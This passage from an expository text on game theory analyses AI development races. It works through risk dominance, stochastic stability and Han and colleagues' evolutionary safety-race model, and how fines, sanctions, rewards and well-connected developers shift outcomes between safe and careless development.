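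With many players, Morris and Shin find that each acts as if every possible share of the others choosing a given action were equally likely. This belief gives a different answer from treating each rival's choice as an independent coin flip. In the earlier three-developer example, Safe has a payoff of 1 if all three choose it and 0 otherwise, while Unsafe has a payoff of 0.3. If it is equally likely that zero, one or two rivals choose Safe, its expected payoff is 1/3, slightly better than Unsafe. With a fourth developer, Safe's expected payoff falls to 1/4, and Unsafe is better. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure for larger games gives each rival an independent 70% chance of choosing Safe in this example. With four developers, Safe's expected payoff is then 0.7³, or about 0.34, so Safe is still better, and Unsafe becomes better only with a fifth developer. The two theories therefore disagree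 about a race between four developers, although they agree for two players.

The global-game result also weakens in richer games. Pauzner and coauthors extend it to any number of players and actions, provided that a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. A single pattern of behaviour still remains as the errors vanish, but which one may depend on fine details of the errors. Van Damme writes that players may reason differently in settings where the model does not apply.

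### Counting the mistakes that upset an equilibrium

Few people carry out dozens of rounds of elimination before they act, and two papers from 1993 derive the risk-dominant equilibrium without assuming that they do. Kandori, Mailath and Rob, in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, study a finite population whose members usually switch to the best reply to the population's current play, but occasionally choose at random. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, players usually choose the best reply to a sample of recent play. In both models, a population that reaches all-Safe or all-Unsafe stays there until enough people make mistakes.

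The belief threshold determines how many mistakes it takes to move a population from one equilibrium to the other. Suppose 100 players face the worked stag hunt, in which Safe is the better reply if more than 75% of others choose it. Starting from all-Safe, about 25 players must choose Unsafe by mistake before Unsafe becomes the best reply for everyone else. Starting from all-Unsafe, about 75 must choose Safe by mistake. If each mistake has a small probability ε, the chances of these two events shrink roughly like ε²⁵ and ε⁷⁵. The second is smaller by a factor of about ε⁵⁰, so as mistakes become rarer the population spends almost all its time at all-Unsafe, which game theorists call the stochastically stable state.

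Only the threshold enters the count, so a larger shared gain that leaves the threshold at 75% makes no difference to it.

The result describes where the population spends its time over an unlimited period, and moving from one equilibrium to another can take a very long time. If each of the 100 players independently makes a mistake in 5% of rounds, 25 or more will do so in the same round about once in 55 billion rounds. Over any realistic period, a population that starts at all-Safe would therefore stay there, even though all-Unsafe is the stochastically stable state.

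Glenn Ellison's 1993 paper *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* shows that the wait can be much shorter if people respond only to their neighbours. Suppose the 100 players are in a circle and each responds to the two beside it. If one of a player's neighbours plays Unsafe by mistake, the player sees only 50% playing Safe, which is below the 75% threshold, and switches to Unsafe. Two adjacent mistakes are enough to make Unsafe spread in both directions, and with the same 5% error rate such a pair appears about once every five rounds. If no one else makes a mistake, Unsafe takes over the circle in 49 more rounds. A group of Safe players surrounded by Unsafe ones shrinks from its edges, so local contact speeds up the move to the risk-dominant outcome but does little to speed up the move back.

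### Imitation and uneven mistakes

These results change if people copy success instead of choosing a best reply. *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) is the best-known example. In its model, players meet in random pairs, see how much each action earned on average, and copy the one that earned more. In the worked game, two players who choose Safe by mistake and happen to meet each get 12, while everyone else gets 7. The rest of the population can then copy them, so two mistakes are enough to move the population away from all-Unsafe.

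Leaving all-Safe takes twelve mistakes. If twelve careless players each meet a careful one, they get 11 apiece, and the damage to their partners lowers the average for Safe to 10.9. With only eleven careless players, the average for Safe would be slightly above 11. Reaching all-Safe, the efficient equilibrium, now takes only two mistakes, so it is stochastically stable. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* finds a similar contrast in a wider class of stag hunts. Cultural learning, in which people copy those who do better, leads to cooperation more often than individual learning, in which each person forms beliefs and responds to them.

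The advantage of imitation comes from luck in the matching, since the two careful players earn 12 only because neither of them met a careless one. In a single market with four developers, careful developers cannot avoid careless ones, because each developer competes with the other three. If two of the four are careful, each careful developer averages (12 + 4 + 4)/3, or 6.7, over its three rivals, while each careless one averages (11 + 11 + 7)/3, or 9.7, so an imitator would copy the careless pair. Even a lone careless developer among three careful ones averages 11, against 9.3 for each of the others. Copying the most successful firm is therefore a poor way to reach safety when that firm succeeds by lowering the payoffs of its careful rivals.

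Counting mistakes also assumes that they are equally likely in every state of the population. Bergin and Lipman showed in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996) that if the chance of a mistake can vary with the state, suitable rates can make either equilibrium of a stag hunt the long-run outcome. Suppose that mistakes have probability ε while most players choose Unsafe, but only ε⁴ while most choose Safe. The 25 mistakes that upset all-Safe then have a chance of order ε¹⁰⁰, which is smaller than the ε⁷⁵ for leaving all-Unsafe, so all-Safe becomes the stable state. Players might behave like this if those who earn 12 are content and rarely experiment, while those who earn 7 keep looking for something better.

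Bergin and Lipman's result leaves the long-run outcome open unless there is a reason to expect a particular pattern of mistakes. One natural pattern is logit choice, in which players are less likely to make a mistake the more payoff they would lose by it. This favours Unsafe even more strongly than equally likely mistakes do, because the first player to leave all-Safe loses only 1, while the first to leave all-Unsafe loses 3. Adding up the losses along each path with the method in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* gives about 13 for leaving all-Safe and 114 for leaving all-Unsafe, a ratio of roughly one to nine, compared with one to three when all mistakes are equally likely.

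### Learners who like or dislike risk

The calculations so far assume that players care only about their average payoff. The same 2026 paper also covers players who care about both the average and how much their payoff depends on whom they meet. These players value an uncertain payoff R at (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], where E is the average and β measures their attitude to risk. A negative β gives more weight to bad outcomes, a positive β gives more weight to good ones, and as β approaches zero the formula becomes the ordinary average.

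The paper's example has payoffs of a = 4, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 3. Against an opponent equally likely to choose either action, Safe pays 2 on average and Unsafe pays 2.5, so all-Unsafe is risk-dominant. But a player with β = 1 values Safe at 3.3 and Unsafe at 2.6, because the chance of getting 4 weighs heavily. Putting different values of β into the paper's formula for the threshold gives these results for a population of 100:

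| Attitude to risk | Belief threshold for Safe | Mistakes that upset all-Safe | Mistakes that upset all-Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse (β = −1) | 89% | 11 | 90 |
| Neutral (β = 0) | 60% | 40 | 60 |
| Seeking (β = 1) | 29% | 72 | 29 |

The long-run outcome switches from all-Unsafe to all-Safe when β rises above about 0.28. With logit choice, the switch may happen at a different value of β, but greater tolerance of risk still favours the efficient equilibrium. Because Safe is the strategically risky action, greater fear of being exploited leads to a more dangerous technology.

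An equilibrium is selected whatever the players' attitude to risk if it is payoff-dominant and its action also has the better worst case. In a stag hunt, mutual Safe meets this condition only if b is at least as large as c, that is, if a lone careful developer does at least as well as its careless rival. A race that rewards speed probably fails this condition. The worked game with a raised to 15 also fails it, so a sufficiently risk-averse population would end up at all-Unsafe even though mutual Safe is risk-dominant.

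A population can also split, with some players choosing Safe and the rest Unsafe. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2. Risk-seeking players make up 30% of the population and prefer Safe once more than 2% of the population plays it. The other 70% are risk-averse and have a threshold of 88%. If all the risk-seekers choose Safe and all the others choose Unsafe, the share playing Safe is 30%, which is above the first threshold and below the second, so nobody wants to change.

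The average payoff in this split is 1.97, slightly worse than the 2 that everyone gets at all-Unsafe and less than half the 4 at all-Safe. The careful minority does worst, averaging 1.2 against 2.3 for the rest. In a population of 100, three mistakes are enough to reach the split from all-Unsafe and 13 from all-Safe, but leaving it takes at least 28. The players stay divided even though they all have the same payoff function and agree on which outcome is best.

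Mohammadi and colleagues then ask how a planner could move such a population to the efficient equilibrium by making some of its members more tolerant of risk. The planner has to change enough people by a large enough amount. Even a very large change in a few people fails if too many others stay as they were, and a slight change in nearly everyone can also fail. An intermediate effort may produce the split instead of all-Safe.

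### A handful of developers who can talk and watch

The learning models above suit large, anonymous populations, such as drivers choosing a side of the road, better than they suit a few firms that know each other. A driver has little reason to think about how others will react to one person's choice. A major developer can expect its rivals to notice what it does, and may act partly to influence them. None of the learning rules includes this kind of foresight.

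The number of mistakes needed to move between equilibria also changes when there are few players. Suppose two developers take turns revising their choices, and each normally matches the other's last action. One mistake is then enough to move them from mutual Safe to mutual Unsafe or back, so counting mistakes no longer favours either equilibrium. If mistakes that lose more are less likely, mutual Unsafe is favoured again, because the first developer to leave it loses 3, while the first to leave mutual Safe loses 1.

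With four developers who each respond to the other three, a single developer playing Unsafe is enough to upset all-Safe, because the others then see only two of their three rivals (67%) playing Safe, which is below the 75% threshold. If each developer makes a mistake in 5% of rounds, at least one does so in about 19% of rounds. The group can leave all-Unsafe only if at least one developer sees all three rivals playing Safe, and three simultaneous mistakes happen only about once in 2,000 rounds. The group therefore reaches its long-run outcome much sooner than the population of 100 does, and an isolated lapse is more likely to upset all-Safe. A false report that a rival has skipped its precautions could do as much damage as a real lapse.

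Developers who talk to one another can agree to move to Safe together, without waiting for three independent mistakes. The models of rare mistakes leave out this possibility. But the agreement faces Aumann's problem, since a developer that plans to stay careless also wants the others to sign. If the developers can watch one another closely and respond quickly, they do not have to rely on the promise alone, and a developer that breaks it has less time to profit from its rivals' care.

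The global game may fit a different moment in a race, when each developer must commit to a course before it can see what the others have done. Each developer privately estimates what precautions will cost it, and has reason to wonder whether its rivals' estimates are higher. The global game's prediction of mutual Unsafe is most reliable at this point. It becomes less reliable as developers publish their estimates and observe each other's conduct, because both give them shared evidence for their expectations.

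## An evolutionary model of a safety race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies the general imitation models described above to a race between developers of artificial intelligence. It compares the outcome that gives developers the higher payoff with the outcome that imitation leads to, and finds that the two differ over a wide range of risks. The 2020 journal version notes that data on such a race are hard to obtain, so the model is a theoretical baseline rather than a description of particular companies.

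### Rounds, prize and risk

The model has seven quantities:

- W: the number of rounds that a careful developer needs to finish
- B: the prize for finishing first
- b: the income that intermediate products bring in each round, for all developers together
- c: the cost of precautions in each round
- s: the speed of a careless developer, where a careful one has speed 1
- p_r: the probability that a developer who never takes precautions suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned
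- p_fo: the probability, in each round, that a careless developer is found out and earns nothing in that round

Here b and c are the paper's own symbols, not the payoffs b and c of the earlier games.

Developers split each round's income in proportion to their speed. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, two careful developers each receive 2 and spend 1 on precautions, which leaves 1. If only one is careful, it receives 1.6 and keeps 0.6, while its rival gets 2.4. Two careless developers get 2 each. Within a single round, a developer therefore earns more by playing Unsafe whatever its rival does, and two careless developers earn more than two careful ones. The only reason for caution is the risk of disaster, which rises with the share of rounds in which a developer skips precautions. A developer that skips them in half the rounds has a risk of p_r/2.

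The first developer to finish wins the prize, and developers who tie split it. A careless developer needs only W/s rounds, so it always beats a careful one. Han and colleagues average each developer's payoff over the rounds it took, so a careless winner earns sB/W per round from the prize, and two careless developers who tie each earn half that.

A developer follows one of three strategies. It can always play Safe, always play Unsafe, or use the conditionally safe strategy, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last action.

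### Imitation and takeover

In most of the paper's calculations, 100 developers meet in pairs. Occasionally, one developer compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βD)), where D is how much more the other earns and β is the strength of imitation. The probability is 50% when both earn the same, and with β = 0.1 it rises to 88% when the other earns 20 more.

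Developers also try a new strategy at random, but so rarely that each new strategy has either spread to everyone or died out before the next one appears. Everyone therefore uses the same strategy nearly all the time. How long the population spends on each strategy depends on fixation probabilities, which are the chances that a strategy used by a single developer spreads to the whole population. When payoffs don't influence copying, this probability is 1 in 100.

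Han and colleagues call Safe risk-dominant against Unsafe if a lone careful developer is more likely to take over a careless population than a lone careless developer is to take over a careful one. At any mix of the two strategies, the odds of gaining a careful developer rather than losing one are exp(βD), where D is now the average payoff from Safe minus that from Unsafe. The ratio of the two fixation probabilities is the product of these odds over every possible mix, so the payoff differences simply add up. In a population of Z developers, Safe has the advantage when

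(Z − 2) × (mutual Safe payoff − mutual Unsafe payoff) > Z × (payoff of Unsafe against Safe − payoff of Safe against Unsafe).

When the population size Z is large, the factors Z − 2 and Z nearly cancel, leaving the standard test for risk dominance, which compares the strategies' expected payoffs against an opponent equally likely to play either one. But comparing how likely each strategy is to take over the population also works in a prisoner's dilemma, so the paper uses "risk-dominant" more broadly than Harsanyi and Selten did.

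### A short race

A race is short, in the paper's sense, when the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than b. Income from intermediate products and the cost of precautions then hardly matter. Dividing every payoff by B/W and writing q for (1 − p_r)s gives:

| Developer's own action | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | q | q/2 |

Two careful developers split the prize, but a careful developer loses it to a careless rival. A careless developer wins at speed s but keeps the prize only if it avoids disaster, so its payoff contains both s and 1 − p_r.

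Mutual Safe pays each developer more than mutual Unsafe if 1/2 > q/2. That means q < 1, or

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Imitation selects Safe if 1/2 + 0 > q + q/2. That means q < 1/3, or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. The paper calls the range below 0.33 the innovation zone, where Unsafe gives developers a higher payoff and also spreads. The range above 0.78 is the compliance zone, where Safe gives the higher payoff and spreads. In the dilemma zone between them, developers would do better if they all played Safe, but imitation leads them to play Unsafe.

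One of the paper's simulated cases has W = 100, B = 10,000 and a 50% chance of detection. At a disaster probability of 0.6, a lone careless developer among careful ones earns about 60 a round while the others average about 50, so they start to copy it. Once everyone is careless, the average falls to about 31. A lone careful developer then earns about 2, so the others don't copy it.

The conditionally safe strategy does no better in a short race. A developer that starts with one careful round falls behind a careless rival, and copying the rival's speed afterwards never closes the gap, so the rival still takes the whole prize. Detection doesn't help either, because it only removes income from single rounds, not the prize.

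A larger speed advantage raises both boundaries, to 0.67 and 0.89 when s = 3. A race with a disaster probability of 0.5 is in the dilemma zone if carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, but in the innovation zone if it makes them three times as fast.

The innovation zone exists in a short race because the model averages payoffs over rounds. Two careless developers split the same prize as two careful ones and risk losing it. They do better only because they finish sooner, so the prize is averaged over fewer rounds. Averaging would make sense if a developer could start another equally valuable race straight away. If developers instead cared about their total winnings, mutual Safe would give a higher payoff at any positive risk, and the dilemma zone would run from 0 to 0.67 whatever the speed advantage.

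### Two games in one zone

The dilemma zone, which Han and colleagues treat as a single region that calls for regulation, contains two different games. Mutual Unsafe is an equilibrium throughout the zone, since a careful developer gets nothing against a careless one. Mutual Safe is an equilibrium only if 1/2 ≥ q, that is, if p_r is at least 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 for s = 1.5.

| Disaster probability (s = 1.5) | Game | Pays developers more | Imitation selects |
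|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe is dominant and efficient | Mutual Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Prisoner's dilemma | Mutual Safe | Unsafe |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Stag hunt | Mutual Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Stag hunt | Mutual Safe | Safe |

The dilemma zone consists of the prisoner's dilemma, which covers a range of 1/(2s), and the risk-dominated part of the stag hunt, which covers a range of 1/(6s). The prisoner's dilemma therefore makes up three quarters of the zone, whatever the speed advantage. In that part, the players will not both choose Safe even if each trusts the other to be cautious.

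In the stag hunt, a developer does better to be careful if it is confident enough that its rival will be careful too. The confidence it needs is q/(1 − q), which is 82% at a disaster probability of 0.7, 60% at 0.75 and 18% at 0.9. Even at 0.9, a developer that is sure its rival will race does better to race as well, because a 10% chance of keeping half the prize is better than no chance.

### A long race

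In a long race, B/W is much smaller than b, so most of a developer's payoff comes from the income it earns each round. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, two careful developers earn 1 each, and two careless ones earn 2(1 − p_r) each. Developers therefore do better if both play Safe than if both are careless when the probability of disaster, p_r, is above 0.5. The speed advantage, s, does not affect this threshold, because two equally fast developers split the same income at any speed.

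A developer that always plays Safe does badly against careless rivals. Imitation favours it over a careless developer only if the sum of its payoffs against the two kinds of rival is larger, which requires 1 + 0.6 > (1 − p_r)(2.4 + 2), or p_r > 0.64. The conditionally safe strategy does much better because it falls behind only in the first round and then matches its rival, a negligible loss over a long race. The paper gives it an average payoff of 2 against a careless rival, so imitation favours it when 1 + 2 > (1 − p_r)(2 + 2), or p_r > 0.25.

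Between 0.25 and 0.5, the dilemma is reversed. At 0.4, developers average 1.2 each in a careless population and 1 in a conditionally safe one, yet imitation favours conditionally safe developers. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator who wants to raise social welfare in such a race should promote risk-taking.

This conclusion depends on a doubtful payoff. After the first round, a conditionally safe developer with a careless rival skips precautions as often as the rival, but the paper applies the risk of disaster only to the rival. A follow-up on the same model, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), makes the risk depend on the precautions the winning team skipped. That may explain the payoff, since the conditionally safe developer never beats a careless one, but it would mean that a losing developer faces no danger from its own shortcuts. If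 both developers faced the same risk, the condition would be 1 + 2(1 − p_r) > 4(1 − p_r), which again gives p_r > 0.5, and the reversed dilemma would disappear.

The boundaries below come from the paper's formulas, using different race lengths, with B = 10,000 and the other values as before. In the last column, the conditionally safe developer has the same disaster risk as its careless rival.

| Rounds | Mutual Safe pays more above | Conditionally safe play selected above | Selected above, with equal risk |
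|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 2,500 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With the paper's payoffs, the dilemma reverses at about 9,100 rounds. With equal risk, it never reverses, because the selected boundary cannot fall below the collective one. A longer race still helps, because it narrows the range in which developers are too careless from 0.44 at 100 rounds to almost zero at a million.

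If others catch a careless developer in half the rounds of a long race, its careful rival collects all the income for those rounds, and even the strategy of always playing Safe is favoured at every disaster probability. The paper finds that this monitoring reduces what developers earn where the risk is low.

### More teams

In a short race among N teams, all the careless teams tie for first place. If k teams are careful, each of the N − k careless teams expects q/(N − k). A careful team gets 1/N if all the others are careful and nothing otherwise.

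In a large population, the comparison of takeovers gives equal weight to every possible number of careful rivals, from none to N − 1. Adding up the payoffs gives 1/N for Safe and q(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N) for Unsafe. With H_N standing for the sum in brackets, imitation selects Safe when

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s).

The other two boundaries are simpler. Mutual Safe pays more than mutual Unsafe if q < 1, as before. It is an equilibrium only if 1/N ≥ q, because a single careless team takes the entire prize from all the others. For s = 1.5:

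| Teams | Mutual Safe pays more above | Mutual Safe is an equilibrium above | Imitation selects Safe above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Adding teams does not change what is in the collective interest, but it makes caution harder to achieve because a larger group is more likely to include at least one careless team. It also increases the share of the dilemma zone that is a prisoner's dilemma, from 75% with two teams to 88% with five.

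Morris and Shin derive the same belief for global games, that every number of careful rivals is equally likely, so two quite different theories give the same boundary here. Assuming instead that each rival is independently careful with probability one half would give higher boundaries, 0.90 for three teams and 0.98 for five.

In a long race, precautions become less worthwhile for the developers themselves as the number of teams, N, grows. The total income b stays the same while every careful team pays c, so mutual Safe can be better for them only if b is larger than Nc. With b = 6, c = 1 and no detection, the collective boundary rises from 0.33 for two teams to 0.83 for five.

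### Disasters that spread to careful developers

In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues also consider disasters in which a careful rival loses a fraction γ of its payoff. This loss changes neither boundary in a short race, even at γ = 1. In a long race with the values used above, it raises the boundary for conditionally safe play from 0.25 to 0.33 at γ = 0.5 and to 0.5 at γ = 1.

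The apparent robustness of the short-race result follows from the payoff table. A careful developer with a careless rival already gets none of the prize, so a shared disaster cannot reduce its share. In the model, the careful developer also gets nothing when a setback affects only the careless rival, although one might expect the careful developer to then finish and collect the prize.

The results change considerably if setbacks are private and independent, and whoever avoids one collects the full prize. The payoff of Safe against Unsafe rises from 0 to p_r, and that of Unsafe against Unsafe rises from q/2 to q(1 + p_r)/2. With s = 1.5, mutual Safe is then better for the developers when p_r is above 0.58, and the comparison of takeovers favours Safe above 0.59, so the dilemma zone almost vanishes. The game in this range is also no longer a stag hunt, because each developer prefers Safe if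 its rival plays Unsafe and Unsafe if its rival plays Safe.

The dilemma zone is therefore wide only if a careful developer cannot win the race after its rival fails. A disaster that destroyed the prize or led governments to shut down the whole field would prevent such a win, but a product failure at one company probably would not.

The size of the dilemma zone also depends on the assumption that the winner takes the whole prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of models of this kind, notes that advanced AI may support several solutions side by side. If two developers split the final prize in proportion to their speed, as they already split b, and the rest of the short-race model stays the same, the zone for s = 1.5 runs only from 0.33 to 0.45.

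### Whose welfare the model counts

Han and colleagues use "social welfare" to mean the developers' average payoff, which leaves out users and the public. The model therefore places a race in the innovation zone, where restraint counts as a loss, regardless of the harm a disaster would do to anyone outside the industry. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, accepts that the right regulation of a short race depends on balancing the desired speed of innovation against its "negative externalities", meaning harm to third parties. But the formula for the collective boundary has no term for such harm.

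One extra term is enough to show its effect. Suppose that for every unit of payoff a developer loses in a disaster, outsiders lose L units. In a short race, mutual Safe is still worth 1/2 per developer, while mutual Unsafe is now worth s(1 − p_r − Lp_r)/2. Mutual Safe is better overall when

p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + L).

With s = 1.5, the collective boundary falls from 0.33 to 0.17 when L = 1 and to 0.03 when L = 9. Imitation still selects Safe only when the disaster probability is above 0.78, because the developers' own payoffs have not changed. When L = 9, a race with a disaster probability of 0.1 therefore moves from the innovation zone into the dilemma zone, and the advice changes from leaving it alone to restraining it.

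Outsiders may also gain from getting the technology sooner. If success is worth as much to them as to the developers, the boundary for L = 9 is 0.06 instead of 0.03. Counting these gains can bring the boundary back towards 0.33 but never above it, as long as a disaster harms outsiders.

Making developers bear the harm would also lower the threshold above which imitation selects Safe. If L = 1 and each developer pays for the damage it causes, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.39. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that plan ahead instead of imitating, and likewise find that firms can more easily sustain a slower pace if they take any social losses into account.

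### Unknown risks and few firms

Identifying which zone a real race is in requires values for p_r and s, which the model treats as known and constant. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) acknowledges that data on a technology's risk are usually scarce early on. He therefore looks for policies that work without a risk estimate, such as penalties that apply only to developers who have volunteered to be careful. He also reports that the conflict is weaker when some developers have far more connections than others.

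The length of the race may be just as hard to know and can change during the race. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the discovery of unsafe conduct or a loss of public trust in the technology could make the race longer. The journal version adds that believing there is a race can create one. In the model's terms, developers who think the prize is near have reason to act as they would in a short race, even if they are wrong.

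The choice between full precautions and none is another simplification. Han's 2022 overview suggests that adding mixed or random strategies would make little difference in a short race and more in a long one, but leaves this for later work.

The assumption that developers imitate one another is harder to defend. Han's 2023 article describes a population of 100 development teams, which could be companies or nations, but few technologies have that many serious contenders. The exact condition for a small population shows that the number of developers matters. In a short race with s = 1.5, pairwise imitation selects Safe above 0.85 with five developers and above 0.90 with three. It never selects Safe with only two, because the careless developer earns more whenever they differ.

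Imitators in the model also compare expected payoffs, which include the chance of disaster, whereas real firms can only copy what they see. Before the first disaster, careless developers' gains are visible but their expected losses are not, so imitation would favour Unsafe even in the model's compliance zone.

Researchers have since run similar games with people, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), and with language models, in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). The second paper uses the evolutionary prediction only as a qualitative benchmark, because language models responding to prompts are not an evolving population.

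## How penalties, rewards and commitments change the selected outcome

In the evolutionary model's dilemma zone, developers would do better if they all played Safe, but imitation leads them to play Unsafe. Penalties, rewards and binding agreements can shift them to Safe by changing the payoffs, most simply through a fine.

### How large a fine needs to be

Suppose a regulator fines a developer an amount f whenever it plays Unsafe, which lowers both c and d by f. The payoffs in the worked stag hunt become 12, 4, 11 − f and 7 − f. Safe does better against a rival equally likely to choose either action if 12 + 4 exceeds (11 − f) + (7 − f), so any fine above 1 makes mutual Safe risk-dominant. Mutual Unsafe remains an equilibrium unless the fine exceeds 3, when 7 − f falls below 4.

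The worked prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 12, 2, 13 and 7, needs larger fines:

| Effect of the fine | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual Safe becomes an equilibrium | No fine needed | Above 1 |
| Mutual Safe becomes risk-dominant | Above 1 | Above 3 |
| Mutual Unsafe stops being an equilibrium | Above 3 | Above 5 |

A fine of 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt with a belief threshold of 75%, the same as in the worked stag hunt example. A developer will then play Safe if it is more than 75% confident that the other will too, but mutual Unsafe is still risk-dominant.

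In both games, the fine needed to make Safe risk-dominant is 2 lower than the fine needed to make it dominant. The difference is half of m, the bonus that each developer gets only if both are careful. A developer that gives its rival an even chance of playing Safe expects half the bonus, so the fine has to cover only the rest of the cost of caution. For Safe to be dominant, it must be the better reply even to a careless rival, so the fine has to cover the whole cost. Without complementarity, m is zero and the two fines are equal.

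When carelessness is harder to detect, the gap widens between the fine needed to make Safe risk-dominant and the fine needed to make it dominant. In the stag hunt, a regulator who catches one careless developer in ten needs a fine of over 10 to make Safe risk-dominant and over 30 to make it dominant.

The lower fine may still fail if developers are already playing Unsafe. With a fine of 2 in the stag hunt, two developers that both play Unsafe get 5 each, and one that switches to Safe alone gets 4. The fine reduces how likely a developer must think its rival is to play Safe, from 75% to 25%, before Safe becomes the better choice. A developer that expects its rival to play Unsafe will therefore still do the same. In the earlier population of 100, about 25 players would have to choose Safe by mistake in the same round before the others followed, which would almost never happen if mistakes are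 rare. With four developers, one playing Safe is enough, because each of the others then sees a third of its rivals playing Safe.

A regulator could instead start with a fine above 3 and lower it once the developers have switched to Safe. In the stag hunt, mutual Safe would remain an equilibrium even without a fine, and it would remain risk-dominant as long as the fine stayed above 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fine could never fall below 1, because each developer would then gain by skipping precautions again.

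Paying each careful developer a subsidy of f has the same effect on best replies as fining each careless developer f. But if the policy works and all 100 developers play Safe, nobody pays a fine, while a subsidy of 2 costs its funder 200 per round.

### Sanctions and rewards between developers

Developers may also penalise or help one another without a regulator. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds two such strategies to the baseline race. Developers using either strategy always play Safe. A sanctioning developer slows a rival that played Unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. A rewarding developer speeds up a rival that played Safe, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

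Take first a sanction that costs both sides the same amount of speed, u. If u is at least as large as the careless developer's speed s, both stop and neither wins the prize. Imitation then favours sanctioning developers over careless ones throughout the dilemma zone. For smaller values of u in a short race with many rounds, the condition is approximately

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2u).

With s = 1.5, the boundary falls from 0.78 without sanctions to 0.71 when u = 0.5 and to 0.60 when u = 1. These values follow from the paper's payoffs, although the preprint's formula multiplies by the number of rounds where it should divide.

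When u = 1, the careful developer stops and the careless one still wins, at a speed of 0.5. The sanction works because the model averages the prize over rounds, so a slower win is worth less. If developers cared about their total winnings, this sanction would not move the boundary unless it stopped the careless developer or let a careful one overtake it.

In one set of simulations, Han and colleagues had sanctions and rewards each change the affected developers' speeds by 1, and set the disaster probability at 0.75, inside the dilemma zone. The whole population played Unsafe 34% of the time with sanctions and 90% of the time with rewards. Sanctions don't eliminate this outcome because, while everyone plays Safe, developers who never sanction do just as well as those who do. The non-sanctioning developers can gradually replace the sanctioning ones, and Unsafe developers can then return.

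Rewards have a worse version of this problem, because a careful developer that accepts help and gives none beats its helper to the prize. Rewarding developers therefore nearly disappear. They can still displace careless developers before other careful ones replace them, but only if help speeds up the recipient more than it slows the giver. In simulations where helping slowed the giver by 1.5 and sped up the recipient by 3, the population was careless 16% or 0% of the time, depending on the strength of imitation, compared with 26% or 72% under sanctions of the same size. But two developers who reward each other in these simulations move at a speed of 2.5, while a careless one moves at 1.5. Help on this scale removes the trade-off between safety and speed, which few real forms of cooperation could do.

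Sanctions can also suppress carelessness when it makes developers better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Suppose a sanction cuts the careful developer's speed from 1 to 0.7 and the careless one's from 1.5 to 0.5, so the careful developer wins. If the probability of disaster is 0.25, the careful developer earns 0.7 of B/W, the prize per round, while careless developers earn an average of about 0.56 against each other. The others therefore copy the careful developer, and once everyone is careful the average falls to 0.5, 11% less than when everyone was careless.

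Rewards did not have this effect in the low-risk simulations, because careless developers soon took over again. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown, and strong sanctions when there is early evidence that it is high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

### Races with a few highly connected developers

The effect of an intervention may also depend on which developers it reaches. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* replaces random pairing with networks in which developers race against their neighbours, add up their payoffs across these races, and copy neighbours who earn more. On a grid of 1,024 developers with four neighbours each, the results barely differ from the baseline model's. On networks of 1,000 developers where most have few neighbours and a handful have very many, careless development becomes much less common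 in the dilemma zone of a short race.

A hypothetical hub with 40 neighbours shows why a few large players can help. At s = 1.5 and a disaster probability of 0.5, a hub with careful neighbours earns 30B/W if it is careless and 20B/W if it is careful. But neighbours copy a successful hub, and once they have all copied the careless one, its payoff falls to 15B/W, below the 20B/W of a careful hub with careful neighbours. This advantage depends on adding up a developer's payoffs across all its neighbours. When the simulations divide that total by the number of neighbours, the results are roughly those of the baseline model.

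The paper also tests what happens if some developers play Safe whatever they earn, starting with the best-connected ones. In a short race with a disaster probability of 0.5, making a few of these hubs always play Safe sharply reduces carelessness among the other developers. At a probability of 0.1, where developers do better when careless, carelessness falls more gradually. In a fully connected population, making 10% of developers always play Safe has very little effect on the rest.

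In a long race, the same intervention can easily make developers more careful than is best for their payoffs. Making only the largest hub always play Safe is usually enough to make the entire population careful. With a disaster probability of 0.1 and a 60% chance of detection, developers would average a payoff of about 1.15 per round if all were careless and 1 if all were careful, so the change lowers their average payoff by about 13%.

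The result has limited application to a race between a few leading developers who all compete with one another. In the model, the advantage comes from competing in many more races than others do, but these developers all have the same number of rivals, even if they differ greatly in size.

### Voluntary commitments with penalties for breach

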